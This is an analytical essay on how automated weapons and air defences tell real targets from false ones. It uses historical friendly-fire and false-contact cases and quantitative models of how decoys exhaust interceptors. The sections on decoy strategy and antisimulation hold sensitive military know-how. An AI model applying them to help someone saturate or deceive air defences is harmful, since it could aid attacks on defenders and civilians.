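The consequences are worst after the fighting ends. The soldiers leave, so the base rate of valid targets falls to zero, but the mine keeps working. The Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners against these weapons, recorded at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2023. Of the victims whose status was known, 84 per cent were civilians.

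The rule is also easy to exploit. An army can push a heavy roller through a minefield and set off each mine in its path. But a mine can be useful without exploding, because soldiers slow down or go around once they know it is there. Fences and warning signs can also keep civilians out without making the minefield much less useful.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but not those a soldier detonates remotely. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. They judged that the military value of a barrier near the border outweighed the danger. This is easier to argue if the mines stay in marked fields and someone removes them afterwards.

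#### The Battle of the Pips, 1943

In July 1943 the US Navy was blockading Kiska, an Alaskan island under Japanese occupation. Just after midnight on 26 July, radars on two battleships and two cruisers showed ships about 15 miles away. The radars on a third cruiser, the San Francisco, and on all the destroyers showed nothing. The battleships and cruisers opened fire anyway and in half an hour used 518 14-inch and 487 8-inch shells, according to *The Aleutians Campaign, 1942–43* (Cox, 2018). Lookouts reported enemy flares and torpedo wakes, but a morning search found no sign that any ship had been there.

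Radar officers later suggested that the echoes came from Amchitka, an island about 110 miles away, according to *Softening Up Kiska*, an account by US naval intelligence. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. If a distant object's echo arrives after the radar has sent its next pulses, the object appears much closer than it is. For one battleship, a true range of 223,000 yards would have looked like 23,000. Another theory is that the echoes came from flocks of migrating seabirds. In either case, several radars could have picked up the same misleading echo, so their agreement was poor evidence of an enemy fleet, and the blank screen on the San Francisco deserved more weight.

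People ordered this fire, and no standing rule required them to engage every contact. But they had more than a thousand heavy shells fired at radar detections that nobody had identified, and acting on unidentified contacts may also have let a Japanese garrison escape. Two days later a Japanese convoy slipped through fog into Kiska and evacuated 5,183 men in under an hour. Cox says that an earlier unidentified contact, on 23 July, had cleared the way by drawing off the two destroyers guarding the harbour. However, *Softening Up Kiska* dates the gap in the destroyer blockade to 23 and 24 July only, several days before the convoy arrived. If those dates are right, the false contacts may not have caused the escape.

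The clearest loss of life came afterwards. American ships and aircraft bombarded the empty island for two weeks, and some pilots reported fire from air defences that no longer existed. Allied troops landed in fog on 15 August. Anyone they took for a Japanese soldier was on their own side, and seventeen Americans died in friendly-fire incidents before their forces realised that there were no Japanese on the island.

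#### Submarine hunting in the Falklands, 1982

For most of the Falklands War, a single Argentine submarine, the San Luis, opposed the British fleet. According to Harper's *Submarine Operations During the Falklands War* (1994), Britain used 12 ships, 6 submarines and more than 25 helicopters against Argentina's submarines.

On 1 May the San Luis fired a torpedo at two British frigates and missed. The frigates and their helicopters responded with 30 depth charges and numerous torpedoes, killing several whales, according to The National Interest's *How the Falklands War (Thanks to a Stealthy Submarine) Could Have Gone* (2016). Many of the targets that day were false or ambiguous sonar contacts in noisy water, according to War on the Rocks. Harper's chronology mentions an oil slick after one of the depth-charge attacks. An oil slick can indicate a damaged submarine, but the San Luis returned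 home unharmed.

The total number of anti-submarine munitions the British fired in the war is uncertain. The National Interest gives more than 200. An unsourced forum post, *ASW and 1982 South Atlantic War*, lists 314 contacts, 27 torpedoes, 39 depth charges and 15 mortar salvoes. Even at three bombs per salvo, that makes only 111 munitions. On either count, the British fired many munitions at things that were not submarines.

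The British still had good reasons to fire. The San Luis attacked on three days in May, and its faulty equipment did much to save the ships it fired at. Losing an aircraft carrier could have ended the British campaign, whereas a wasted depth charge was a small loss. There were also no civilian submarines to hit. British submarines were at risk, but naval headquarters assigned them to separate patrol areas, so commanders knew roughly where each one was. The fire may also have had some effect without hitting anything, because the San Luis hid on the seabed after its first attack instead of trying again at once.

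#### A Phalanx fires at chaff, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired anti-ship missiles at the US battleship Missouri off Kuwait. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate Jarrett was nearby with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the official account, the gun treated the chaff as a threat and fired at it. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. A British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot down one of the missiles.

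Some people familiar with the incident doubt that account, because chaff drifts slowly and the Phalanx should reject anything that does not move like an incoming missile. They suspect an operator fired the gun by accident, although no evidence of that has emerged. Nobody disputes that the rounds came from the Jarrett. If the official account is right, the Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff that the Missouri had released to defend itself against the missile, and the Missouri was in the line of fire.

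### When engaging everything is right

A system should engage every detection only if even the least convincing one passes the expected-cost rule. For the sensors modelled here, the weakest possible reading has a likelihood ratio of 1/c. Substituting that into the rule gives the condition:

C_FN / C_FP > c × (1 − b)/b

With the c = 100 sensor and equal numbers of targets and non-targets, engaging every detection is justified only if wrongly holding fire is more than 100 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. With 25 non-targets for each target, it must be more than 2,500 times as bad. For a sensor with c = 1,000, these thresholds rise to 1,000 and 25,000. A better sensor makes indiscriminate fire harder to justify because a low score from it is stronger evidence that an object is harmless.

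In practice, the rule makes sense when four conditions hold together:

- **The area is empty of friends and civilians.** If civilians may be present, the legal duty to verify the target applies however bad a miss would be.
- **Shots are cheap and plentiful.** Otherwise C_FP includes the value of a weapon that the defender may soon need.
- **A miss would be catastrophic.** If it would do only modest damage, weak evidence does not justify a shot.
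- **There is no time for a second look.** If there is, looking again usually costs less than firing at the wrong object.

When shots are scarce, a defender has reason to be selective even if failing to stop one threat would be catastrophic. If a ship has one missile and a single hit would sink it, the crew need to be very careful about what they fire at. The search munition is a clear example, since it remains selective even when hitting the target is all that matters.

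Close-in ship defence meets these conditions more closely than most uses of automated weapons. Failing to fire can be deadly. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx was in standby and did not fire. Crews also have very little time, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. A crew that waits for a clear view of the missile may have no chance to fire.

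Each of the gun's rounds is cheap compared with a missile, but the supply is small. A later version of the Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, which allows some 20 seconds of fire, or about ten two-second bursts, before the crew must reload. If the gun fired at every bird and wave its radar detected, it could be empty when a missile arrived. It therefore checks an object's speed and course before firing, and engages everything that moves like an incoming missile rather than everything it detects.

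Having nothing else nearby is the hardest condition for a warship to meet, because warships usually sail with other ships and helicopters. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso shot down a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some rounds hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. The gun had correctly engaged the drone, but it did not detect that the drone was no longer a threat or account for the ship behind it.

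The case for automatic fire at anything that passes the gun's tests is strong for a lone ship under missile attack in open water, but much weaker for a ship in formation or near an air route. That ship's captain can strengthen the case by keeping friendly ships and helicopters out of the gun's field of fire and by leaving automatic mode off until a missile attack is likely.

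## How do decoys work against automated defences?

An attacker who knows what a defence will fire at can build a decoy that triggers it. A gun that engages whatever moves like an incoming missile will also engage a cheap drone that moves like one. Attackers use decoys to exhaust the defender's weapons, draw attention away from the real attack, expose a hidden defence, or provoke a shot that harms somebody else.

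### What decoys are for

The Yugoslav army used decoys to make NATO waste bombs during the Kosovo war of 1999. It set out mock tanks, guns made of logs on old truck wheels, and a false bridge of plastic sheeting. NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid missiles, and they bombed many of the fakes. These decoys protected troops on the ground from aircraft, but an attacker can also use decoys to make a defender use up its interceptors.

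On the first night of the air war against Iraq, in January 1991, the US military sent target drones and gliding decoys towards Baghdad. Iraqi crews tracked and fired at them while aircraft carrying anti-radar missiles followed.

Israel had used a similar trick in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in June 1982, chiefly to find the defences. An enemy can locate a radar only while it is transmitting, so missile crews keep their radars off as long as possible. Israeli drones and decoys imitated an air raid to make Syrian crews switch on their radars, and Israel then destroyed 17 of the 19 missile batteries in one day. Ukraine now does this to Russia. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* relays a Ukrainian commander's account of sending hundreds of drones at a time, some empty and some armed, which forces Russian crews to react and expose their radars. Thomas Withington,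 an air-defence analyst, said in La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* that Russia's systems have "by and large" given up their secrets after years of such raids.

The evidence that attackers use decoys to provoke harm to third parties is much thinner. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, many of them reportedly unarmed Gerberas, cheap foam drones that Russia mostly uses as decoys. Allied aircraft shot several down, the first time NATO had fired on Russian drones, according to ABC News (2025). A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof, though nobody was hurt, and Polish media reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had malfunctioned and hit it. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and a new mission, Eastern Sentry, reinforced the alliance's eastern flank, according to United24 Media's *Why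 Russia's Shahed Drones Are Now Deadlier*. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate, while Russia said that it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Even if it was deliberate, Russia may have wanted to test NATO's reaction rather than cause an accident, though a defender that fires over its own villages risks an accident whatever the sender intended.

### Telling a decoy from a weapon

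Weiner and Rocklin use the term "discrimination" for separating real weapons from everything else. Their main case is a ballistic missile that releases warheads and decoys together. The two usually differ in mass, but no sensor can weigh an object in flight, so the defence has to estimate mass from things it can measure, such as how the object moves. Two objects of equal mass may give different estimates, and this natural spread makes the bell curves of the estimates for warheads and decoys overlap.

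Measurement error makes both curves wider. Suppose the peaks are 4 units apart and each curve has a natural spread (standard deviation) of 1 unit. The sensor's own error adds to that spread according to the formula

combined spread = √(natural spread² + sensor error²)

With the threshold halfway between the peaks, the defence misses the same share of warheads as it wrongly accepts of decoys.

| Sensor error | Combined spread | Warheads missed, and decoys accepted |
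|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 2.00 | 16% |
| 0.87 | 1.32 | 6.5% |
| 0.43 | 1.09 | 3.3% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.3% |

The first halving of the sensor error removes more than half of the mistakes, but the second removes only about 3 percentage points.

The attacker can also make warheads and decoys harder to tell apart. The obvious way is to build decoys that look more like warheads. The reverse, which Weiner and Rocklin call antisimulation, is to make the warheads look like decoys, for example by hiding each one in a balloon and releasing it among empty balloons. A third option is to vary the appearance of every object so that none looks typical of either group.

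Antisimulation works best when the defender does not expect it. Suppose the sensor is perfect and the attacker disguises the warheads so that their curve moves 2 units towards the decoys' curve. A defender who knows this can move the threshold to the new midpoint and miss 16 per cent of the warheads, but one who keeps the old threshold will miss half, because that threshold now lies at the peak of the warheads' curve.

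### Running out of interceptors

Suppose a raid contains 100 attack drones, and the defender has 100 interceptors that each destroy their target 90 per cent of the time. The defender has time for only one shot at each object. The attacker then adds decoys that the defender cannot tell from the real drones, so the defender spreads its interceptors evenly across all the objects.

| Decoys added | Decoy share of the raid | Real drones fired at | Real drones that get through |
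|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 10 |
| 25 | 20% | 80 | 28 |
| 67 | 40% | 60 | 46 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 55 |
| 150 | 60% | 40 | 64 |

Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, a Ukrainian analysis from July 2026, puts the price of a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000. It cites open sources that put the price of a Shahed-136, Russia's standard attack drone, at $50,000 to $70,000. At the midpoints of those ranges, 67 decoys cost about $170,000 and get 36 more attack drones through. Getting the same number through without decoys would take 36 more Shaheds, which would cost about $2.2 million.

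The defender's cost can be far larger. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, by Atkinson and Kress, prices each interceptor missile at $2 million to $10 million. At $2 million each, the 40 interceptors fired at decoys in the third row cost $80 million.

Decoys help the attacker only if they outnumber the defender's spare interceptors and are launched in addition to the real drones. If the defender has 200 interceptors, the attacker would have to add more than 100 decoys before a single extra drone got through. If the attacker can launch only 200 objects in a night, sending 200 real drones gets 110 through, while replacing half of them with decoys gets only 55 through. The advantage of decoys is that they are cheap, and it disappears when the attacker is short of launchers or crews.

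Even a sensor that is mediocre at telling real drones from decoys helps the defender a great deal. In the raid of 100 real drones and 100 decoys, a sensor that gets 16 per cent of each wrong labels 84 real drones and 16 decoys as real, which is exactly as many objects as there are interceptors. The number of real drones that get through falls from 55 to 24. A sensor that gets only 2.3 per cent wrong cuts it to 12, nearly as low as if there had been no decoys.

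### Russia's decoy drones

Russia sends decoys, the Gerbera and the simpler Parodiya, among its attack drones. Most figures for their share of the raids come from Ukraine. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, put it at half in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*) and at about 40 per cent that October (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) lists 3,065 strike drones among the 5,131 launched that December, which also puts the decoys' share at about 40 per cent.

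Estimates published between February and July 2026 are slightly lower:

- **February:** about 37 per cent of 5,059 drones were not of the Shahed type, and most of those were Gerbera-type decoys, according to a monitor published with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.
- **May:** Clément Molin, who analyses open-source data, estimated 30 to 40 per cent, as Militarnyi's *OSINT* reported.
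- **July:** Frontliner gave 35 to 40 per cent for large raids. It also reported that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys during the year.

These figures agree well, but they are not fully independent, since the foundation's monitor draws on the air force's own reports.

The share of decoys has probably fallen since. Russia began using jet-powered attack drones in large numbers over the summer, and by October Ukraine's daily tallies listed jets on one line and Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas together on another, as Ihnat explained in Інше ТВ's *Україна збиває до 85% російських реактивних дронів* (2026). The official count therefore no longer gives a figure for decoys, only an upper limit. Ukraine's General Staff counted more than 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November, of which 1,126 were jets, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down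 83% of Russian drones*. Unless some of the jets were decoys, decoys made up at most about 41 per cent of the total, which would require every slower drone to be a decoy. If 40 per cent of the slower drones were decoys, the share was about 16 per cent.

#### How Ukraine responds

Frontliner says that Ukrainian air defences cannot distinguish decoys from attack drones. Ukraine has instead looked for ways to engage both cheaply. According to Факти ICTV's *РФ оснащує Shahed новим обладнанням і модернізує Герань-5* (2026), Ihnat said in November that, with missiles for Patriot and other systems in short supply, the country relies on jamming and on light defences such as mobile gun teams. He said it stops nearly 90 per cent of drones. Jamming is especially useful against decoys because it does not run out. Atkinson and Kress model it as an effectively unlimited resource used alongside a fixed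 stock of interceptors.

Ukraine also builds small drones that chase and destroy other drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) cites Ukrainian figures that these interceptors had brought down more than 3,500 drones by May 2026. They cost far less than missiles, so a decoy that draws an interceptor achieves much less than one that draws a missile.

Jet-powered drones have since become the bigger problem. The interception rate for long-range drones fell from 90.1 per cent in June to 86.8 per cent in July, which meant 160 additional hits. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, attributes the fall mainly to faster drones. In the November week, Ukraine failed to stop 255 jet-powered drones but only about 70 of the others, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

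Decoys also make success rates hard to interpret. The General Staff reported that Ukraine stopped 91 per cent of the slower drones that week, but this figure counts a jammed Gerbera the same as a destroyed Shahed. If 40 per cent of those drones were decoys and all 70 that got through were Shaheds, then about 15 per cent of the slower Shaheds got through, not 9 per cent. A government that judges its defences by the combined figure could mistake an increase in enemy decoys for an improvement in its defences.

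### When defenders stop believing the alarm

Decoys can harm even a defender with plenty of interceptors, because they lower the share of alarms triggered by real weapons. If two in five objects in a raid are decoys that the sensor cannot distinguish from weapons, at most 60 per cent of alarms are real. If the sensor can partly distinguish them, it makes sense to require stronger evidence before firing, but the defender will then miss more real weapons.

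Suppose that firing at a decoy and ignoring a weapon are equally bad. Under the expected-cost rule, the best threshold is then halfway between the curves when there is one decoy for each weapon, and the sensor described earlier misses 16 per cent of real weapons. With three decoys for each weapon, the best threshold misses 33 per cent, and with nine it misses 54 per cent. The attacker causes these extra misses by changing the base rate, even though the sensor is as good as before and the defender has set it correctly.

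A defender who considers a miss far worse than a wasted shot will keep the threshold for firing low, but will then use up interceptors faster. An analyst quoted by the Kyiv Post said Ukraine can either waste resources on decoys or lose time working out which targets are false, and that Russian drones and missiles can get through either way. *Drone Saturation*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the purpose of such saturation as opening a path for more capable weapons.

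People may also start to discount alarms without making a deliberate decision to do so. Frontliner reports that few Ukrainian civilians now respond to alerts set off by Shahed swarms. Decoys are probably one reason, because an alert means less danger when more of the drones are decoys. But nearly four years of nightly attacks would wear people down anyway, and civilians' behaviour is only indirect evidence of how trained crews behave.

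### What combat models say about discrimination

The munition that attacked everything it met reached its target only 4 per cent of the time, even though nobody had placed the false targets to mislead it. In other models, an opponent chooses how many false targets to use.

Gramann (1963), in *A Combinatorial Model for Determining Penetration Probability of Warheads Accompanied by Decoys*, assumes that the defender sees the whole raid at once, spreads its interceptors evenly and cannot discriminate at all. Against six interceptors that each work 75 per cent of the time, an attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one warhead through has several choices:

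| Warheads | Decoys needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |

Adding a second warhead reduces the number of decoys the attacker needs by 33, but adding a fifth reduces it by only one. Decoys are therefore most useful in moderate numbers alongside several real weapons. Gramann also notes that an attacker can do better by sending the warheads and decoys in waves, because the defender must then commit interceptors without knowing how many more are coming.

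Distinguishing real targets from decoys takes time. *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys* (Gaver and Jacobs, 1997) models a firefight between a peacekeeping force and an armed group that mixes with civilians. If there are as many civilians as fighters and the peacekeepers cannot tell them apart, the peacekeepers' fire is at most half as effective as it would be against fighters alone, and it also kills civilians.

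Perfect discrimination stops Blue from shooting civilians, but Blue still spends time checking them. With equally good shooters on both sides, 100 Red fighters and 50 civilians, a Blue force of 120 that never misidentifies anyone still loses, while a force of 130 wins. If Blue recognises only 80 per cent of the fighters, 130 is no longer enough and it needs up to 140. The disadvantage from checking civilians depends on how long each check takes. The paper mentions an alternative version, suggested by another analyst, in which checking takes no time and a Blue force with perfect discrimination would fight as if the civilians were not present. Software that identifies objects quickly and correctly could bring a real defence closer to that version.

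Decoys can also use up a defender's time. *The Effect of Decoys in IED Warfare* (Lin and Washburn, 2010) examines fake roadside bombs, which do no damage but force clearance patrols to stop and deal with them. Suppose the patrols on a road have ten hours a day for clearing bombs and each fake takes half an hour. Ten fakes a day halve the time left for finding real bombs. Twenty leave none, and with more than that, fakes pile up faster than the patrols can remove them. Lin and Washburn conclude that insurgents should use fakes in large numbers or not at all. They had seen no systematic use of fakes for this purpose in Iraq or Afghanistan, and suggested that planting a fake is about as risky as planting a real bomb, so it saves the insurgent little.

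All three models treat the defender's ability to tell decoys from real threats as fixed during the fight. In practice, the defender studies wreckage and recordings between raids, and the attacker changes the decoys in response, so an advantage on either side may not last long.

### Why attackers don't rely on decoys alone

A convincing decoy takes more resources than a crude one. On a ballistic missile the main constraint is weight, because a heavy decoy that behaves like a warhead takes up room that a warhead could have used. Weiner and Rocklin consider a missile that can carry ten warheads, any of which the attacker can replace with ten decoys. Against eight perfect interceptors, the best attack uses no decoys, because ten warheads already outnumber the interceptors. Decoys become worthwhile as the number of interceptors grows.

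Light decoys are easier to recognise, but they can still overload the sensor that identifies them. A precise radar may have time to examine only a few objects in detail. If 11 objects arrive and the radar can examine 5, the defence has to guess about the other 6. Weiner and Rocklin propose putting a crude but fast filter first, which discards the obvious decoys and passes only the doubtful objects to the precise radar. When interceptors are scarce, the filter and the radar together perform far better than either alone.

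Combining different kinds of sensor also makes decoys harder to build, because they must match the real weapon in several ways. A reflector can give a small foam drone the radar echo of a bigger one, but it doesn't change how the drone looks on a thermal camera or how its engine sounds. If two sensors each get 16 per cent of objects wrong and their errors are independent, combining their measurements reduces the error to about 8 per cent. Combining two radars that respond to the same reflector would help much less. Ukraine has a large network of microphones that listen for drones, but sound alone may not distinguish a Gerbera from a Shahed, because both have piston engines.

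Defenders can use decoys as well. Network administrators, for instance, set up fake servers that no legitimate user has any reason to touch.

Even a defender who could recognise every Gerbera could not safely ignore them. Ihnat warned in 2025 that they can carry explosives, and Adevărul's *O nouă provocare pentru apărarea antiaeriană ucraineană* reports that Russia also uses them to find air-defence positions and, in one case, apparently to carry a smaller attack drone. If 1 Gerbera in 10 carried a charge that would do $200,000 of damage on average, letting one with an unknown payload pass would have an expected cost of $20,000. That would justify firing a $5,000 interceptor drone but not a $2 million missile, so the right response depends more on which weapons the defender has available than on whether the object is a decoy.

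Russia has since made the distinction between decoys and weapons less clear. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the Gerbera, carries a 25-kilogram warhead and can fly 1,200 kilometres (Kyiv Independent, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*). This is a form of antisimulation, because a crew that has learned not to spend missiles on Gerberas may now let a real weapon through. The agency says that a drone found on Poland's Baltic coast in mid-September 2026 was a Gerbera-2 carrying its warhead.

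## Why have air defences shot down the wrong aircraft?

Air defences also shoot down aircraft that nobody has disguised as a target. In four of the five losses described here, the sensors were tracking a real aircraft, but the software or the crew misidentified it. In the fifth, the system may have fired at a missile that did not exist and hit a nearby jet.

### Patriot, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornados were flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) recounts that the leading jet landed safely. The second began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a missile hit it when it was about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from a US Patriot battery.

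The battery's radar had tracked the Tornado, but its IFF query brought no reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that British investigators suspected a power failure in the jet's IFF equipment, although it had seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. The track matched the Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, listed the breadth of those criteria among the causes. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available, rather than on those Iraq was likely to fire. Broad criteria make the system more likely to recognise an unfamiliar missile, but they also match a jet descending fast towards the battery.

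The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. They could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, however, so mislabelling the aircraft as one allowed the crew to fire. It did so when the supposed missile was little more than a minute away.

The American and British inquiries agreed on the sequence of events but emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists the classification criteria, the rules for engaging anti-radiation missiles, the crew's training and the battery's "autonomous" operation as contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means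 that the battery had no link to its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself.

The British list is more useful. With narrower classification criteria, the Tornado would have appeared as an unidentified aircraft even with a dead transponder, and the battery had no orders to engage unidentified aircraft. Shukla argues that a pause might also have given the software time to correct its label. Pausing would have been dangerous if Iraq had been firing anti-radiation missiles, but nobody expected that threat in the area.

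Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board says the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre gives a different account in *Army of None* (2018). Interference between several Patriot radars produced a false missile track, and a commander ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers released two interceptors. They found no missile, and their seekers locked onto the F/A-18.

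If Scharre is right, the software was not aiming at the jet and so never misidentified it. In that case, better identification of aircraft would not have saved the pilot, but a second sensor that showed no missile might have. According to the Board's public summary, investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the 2003 incidents, so the summary does not settle whether Scharre is right.

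The Board did identify three general weaknesses:

- The IFF equipment performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had made a determined effort to fix it.
- Air-defence units shared much less information than commanders assumed. A battery could be "very much alone", with even the link to its own battalion sometimes weak.
- The operating procedures were largely automatic and suited heavy missile raids, not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

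The Army also had evidence of the classification problem before the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a series of operational tests in which the software misclassified tracks. Later upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and the test results did not reach the people who trained the crews.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The software was wrong in the Tornado case, but fifteen years earlier the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes misread correct data from their ship's computer.

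On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield for both civil and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, tracked the Airbus from shortly after take-off. According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily and transmitted a civil transponder code.

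Under standing procedures, the crew labelled any aircraft leaving that airfield "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator then reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, and after that people in the ship's control room spoke of an F-14. Navy investigators believed that the operator had left the IFF query pointed at the airfield after the Airbus had moved away, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

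The rules of engagement let a captain fire at an aircraft that showed hostile intent, without waiting for it to attack. Captains had a strong reason to do so, because the commander of the Stark had lost his post after failing to defend his ship the year before. The Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings, but most were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Near the end of that time, crew members told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, but it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. The ship's two missiles killed all 290 people on the aircraft.

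The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress, fixation on an expected attack and unconscious distortion of data had led the crew to report a descent. It also found a weakness in the displays, because the large screens showed no altitudes and an operator had to compare successive figures on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

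Later analysts have proposed another explanation for why several people reported a descent that the radar never recorded. As the ships in the area combined their radar pictures, the network gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a distant US aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read out the US aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's, but nobody has proved that this happened.

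The commander of the nearby frigate Sides had access to the same shared picture as Rogers and judged that the aircraft was no threat. His judgement shows that the available data did not make firing unavoidable. Unlike Rogers, however, he was not in the middle of a gun battle, so the comparison does not show that Rogers was unusually careless.

The Navy investigated itself, and its published report did not disclose that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer at the time, acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been there. The omission does not affect the radar recordings, but it matters to whether the ship should have been where an airliner on a scheduled route could look like an attacker.

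### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It expected retaliation and put its air defences on alert, but left Tehran's civil airspace open. Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off from Tehran's main airport at 6:12 a.m. A short-range Tor missile launcher fired at it within three minutes, and all 176 people aboard died.

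In their final report of March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authorities attributed the misidentification to the launcher's alignment. The crew had moved the launcher without resetting its reference for north, so every bearing on its screen was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west from the airport, but on the screen it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

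The error rotated the whole radar picture around the launcher, which hid the important clue that the aircraft had come from the direction of the airport. But rotation doesn't change an object's height, speed or rate of climb, or whether it is approaching the launcher or moving away. The operator's screen still had data on a large aircraft climbing to about 8,000 feet. Iranian commanders said the operator took it for a cruise missile, which would normally fly much lower.

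The rules required approval from a coordination centre. According to the report, the operator described the target over the radio, but the message did not get through. He fired without an answer about 20 seconds later, around 45 seconds after first detecting the aircraft, although his orders were to hold fire in that situation. He fired a second missile half a minute later. A Revolutionary Guard commander had earlier said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The report's longer timeline weakens that excuse, but it still left little time to restore a failed radio link.

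Other governments accepted parts of this account but rejected the report as an explanation of the shootdown. Ukraine accused Iran of trying to hide the true causes. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but it said that Iran had provided no proof for its central claims and had ignored the senior officials who left the airspace open. Agnès Callamard, a UN human rights investigator, found inconsistencies in Iran's explanations. In a civil case that Iran did not defend, an Ontario court ruled in 2021 that the attack was probably intentional.

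The criticism of the evidence is convincing. Iran denied any missile strike for three days, and its civil investigators depended on what the armed forces told them. Outsiders have not been able to check the alignment error or the failed message against original recordings. The Canadian finding is a better basis for judging intent than the Ontario ruling, because the court heard only one side. But even if every detail about the launcher is true, it explains only one crew's mistake. People above the crew decided to keep airliners flying past crews who expected an attack. An Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023 and gave the longest sentence to the launcher's commander.

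### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The jets were from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, and the cruiser was in charge of air and missile defence for the carrier's strike group. The group had just carried out its first attack on the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, and had spent hours defending itself against their missiles and drones.

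Both jets were coming back to land. Shukla, who bases his chronology on the Navy's report, says the first was flying at 300 knots, passing 2,000 feet, and already in contact with the carrier's approach controllers. Most anti-ship missiles fly faster and lower. The ship had detected the jets, but several of its other sources of information were poor. Until shortly beforehand, the crew had kept the main radar's coverage reduced so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had faults, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

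Identification was the worst problem. The ship's IFF had failed an average of 11 times a day in the previous week. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew did not report this to the strike group. Link 16, a data network through which friendly aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had then taken over without learning of the IFF fault. Crew members believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

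A missing IFF reply was much weaker evidence of an enemy than the new shift thought. In the earlier IFF example, a missing reply multiplied the odds that a track was an enemy by 20 when the ship's equipment was working. If that equipment is down, no aircraft appears to answer, so a missing reply leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. Operators who do not know about the fault will conclude that an unknown track is twice as likely to be an enemy as a friend, when it is still ten times as likely to be a friend.

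The captain ordered the shots in self-defence. The strike group worked under "command by negation", which lets a subordinate commander act unless a superior objects. The Gettysburg announced over the radio that it was engaging, and nobody stopped it. The ship detected the tracks at 23:23 GMT, fired at 23:24 and fired again about 40 seconds later, according to Shukla's timeline. Air Force Times puts the shots about a minute later than Shukla does.

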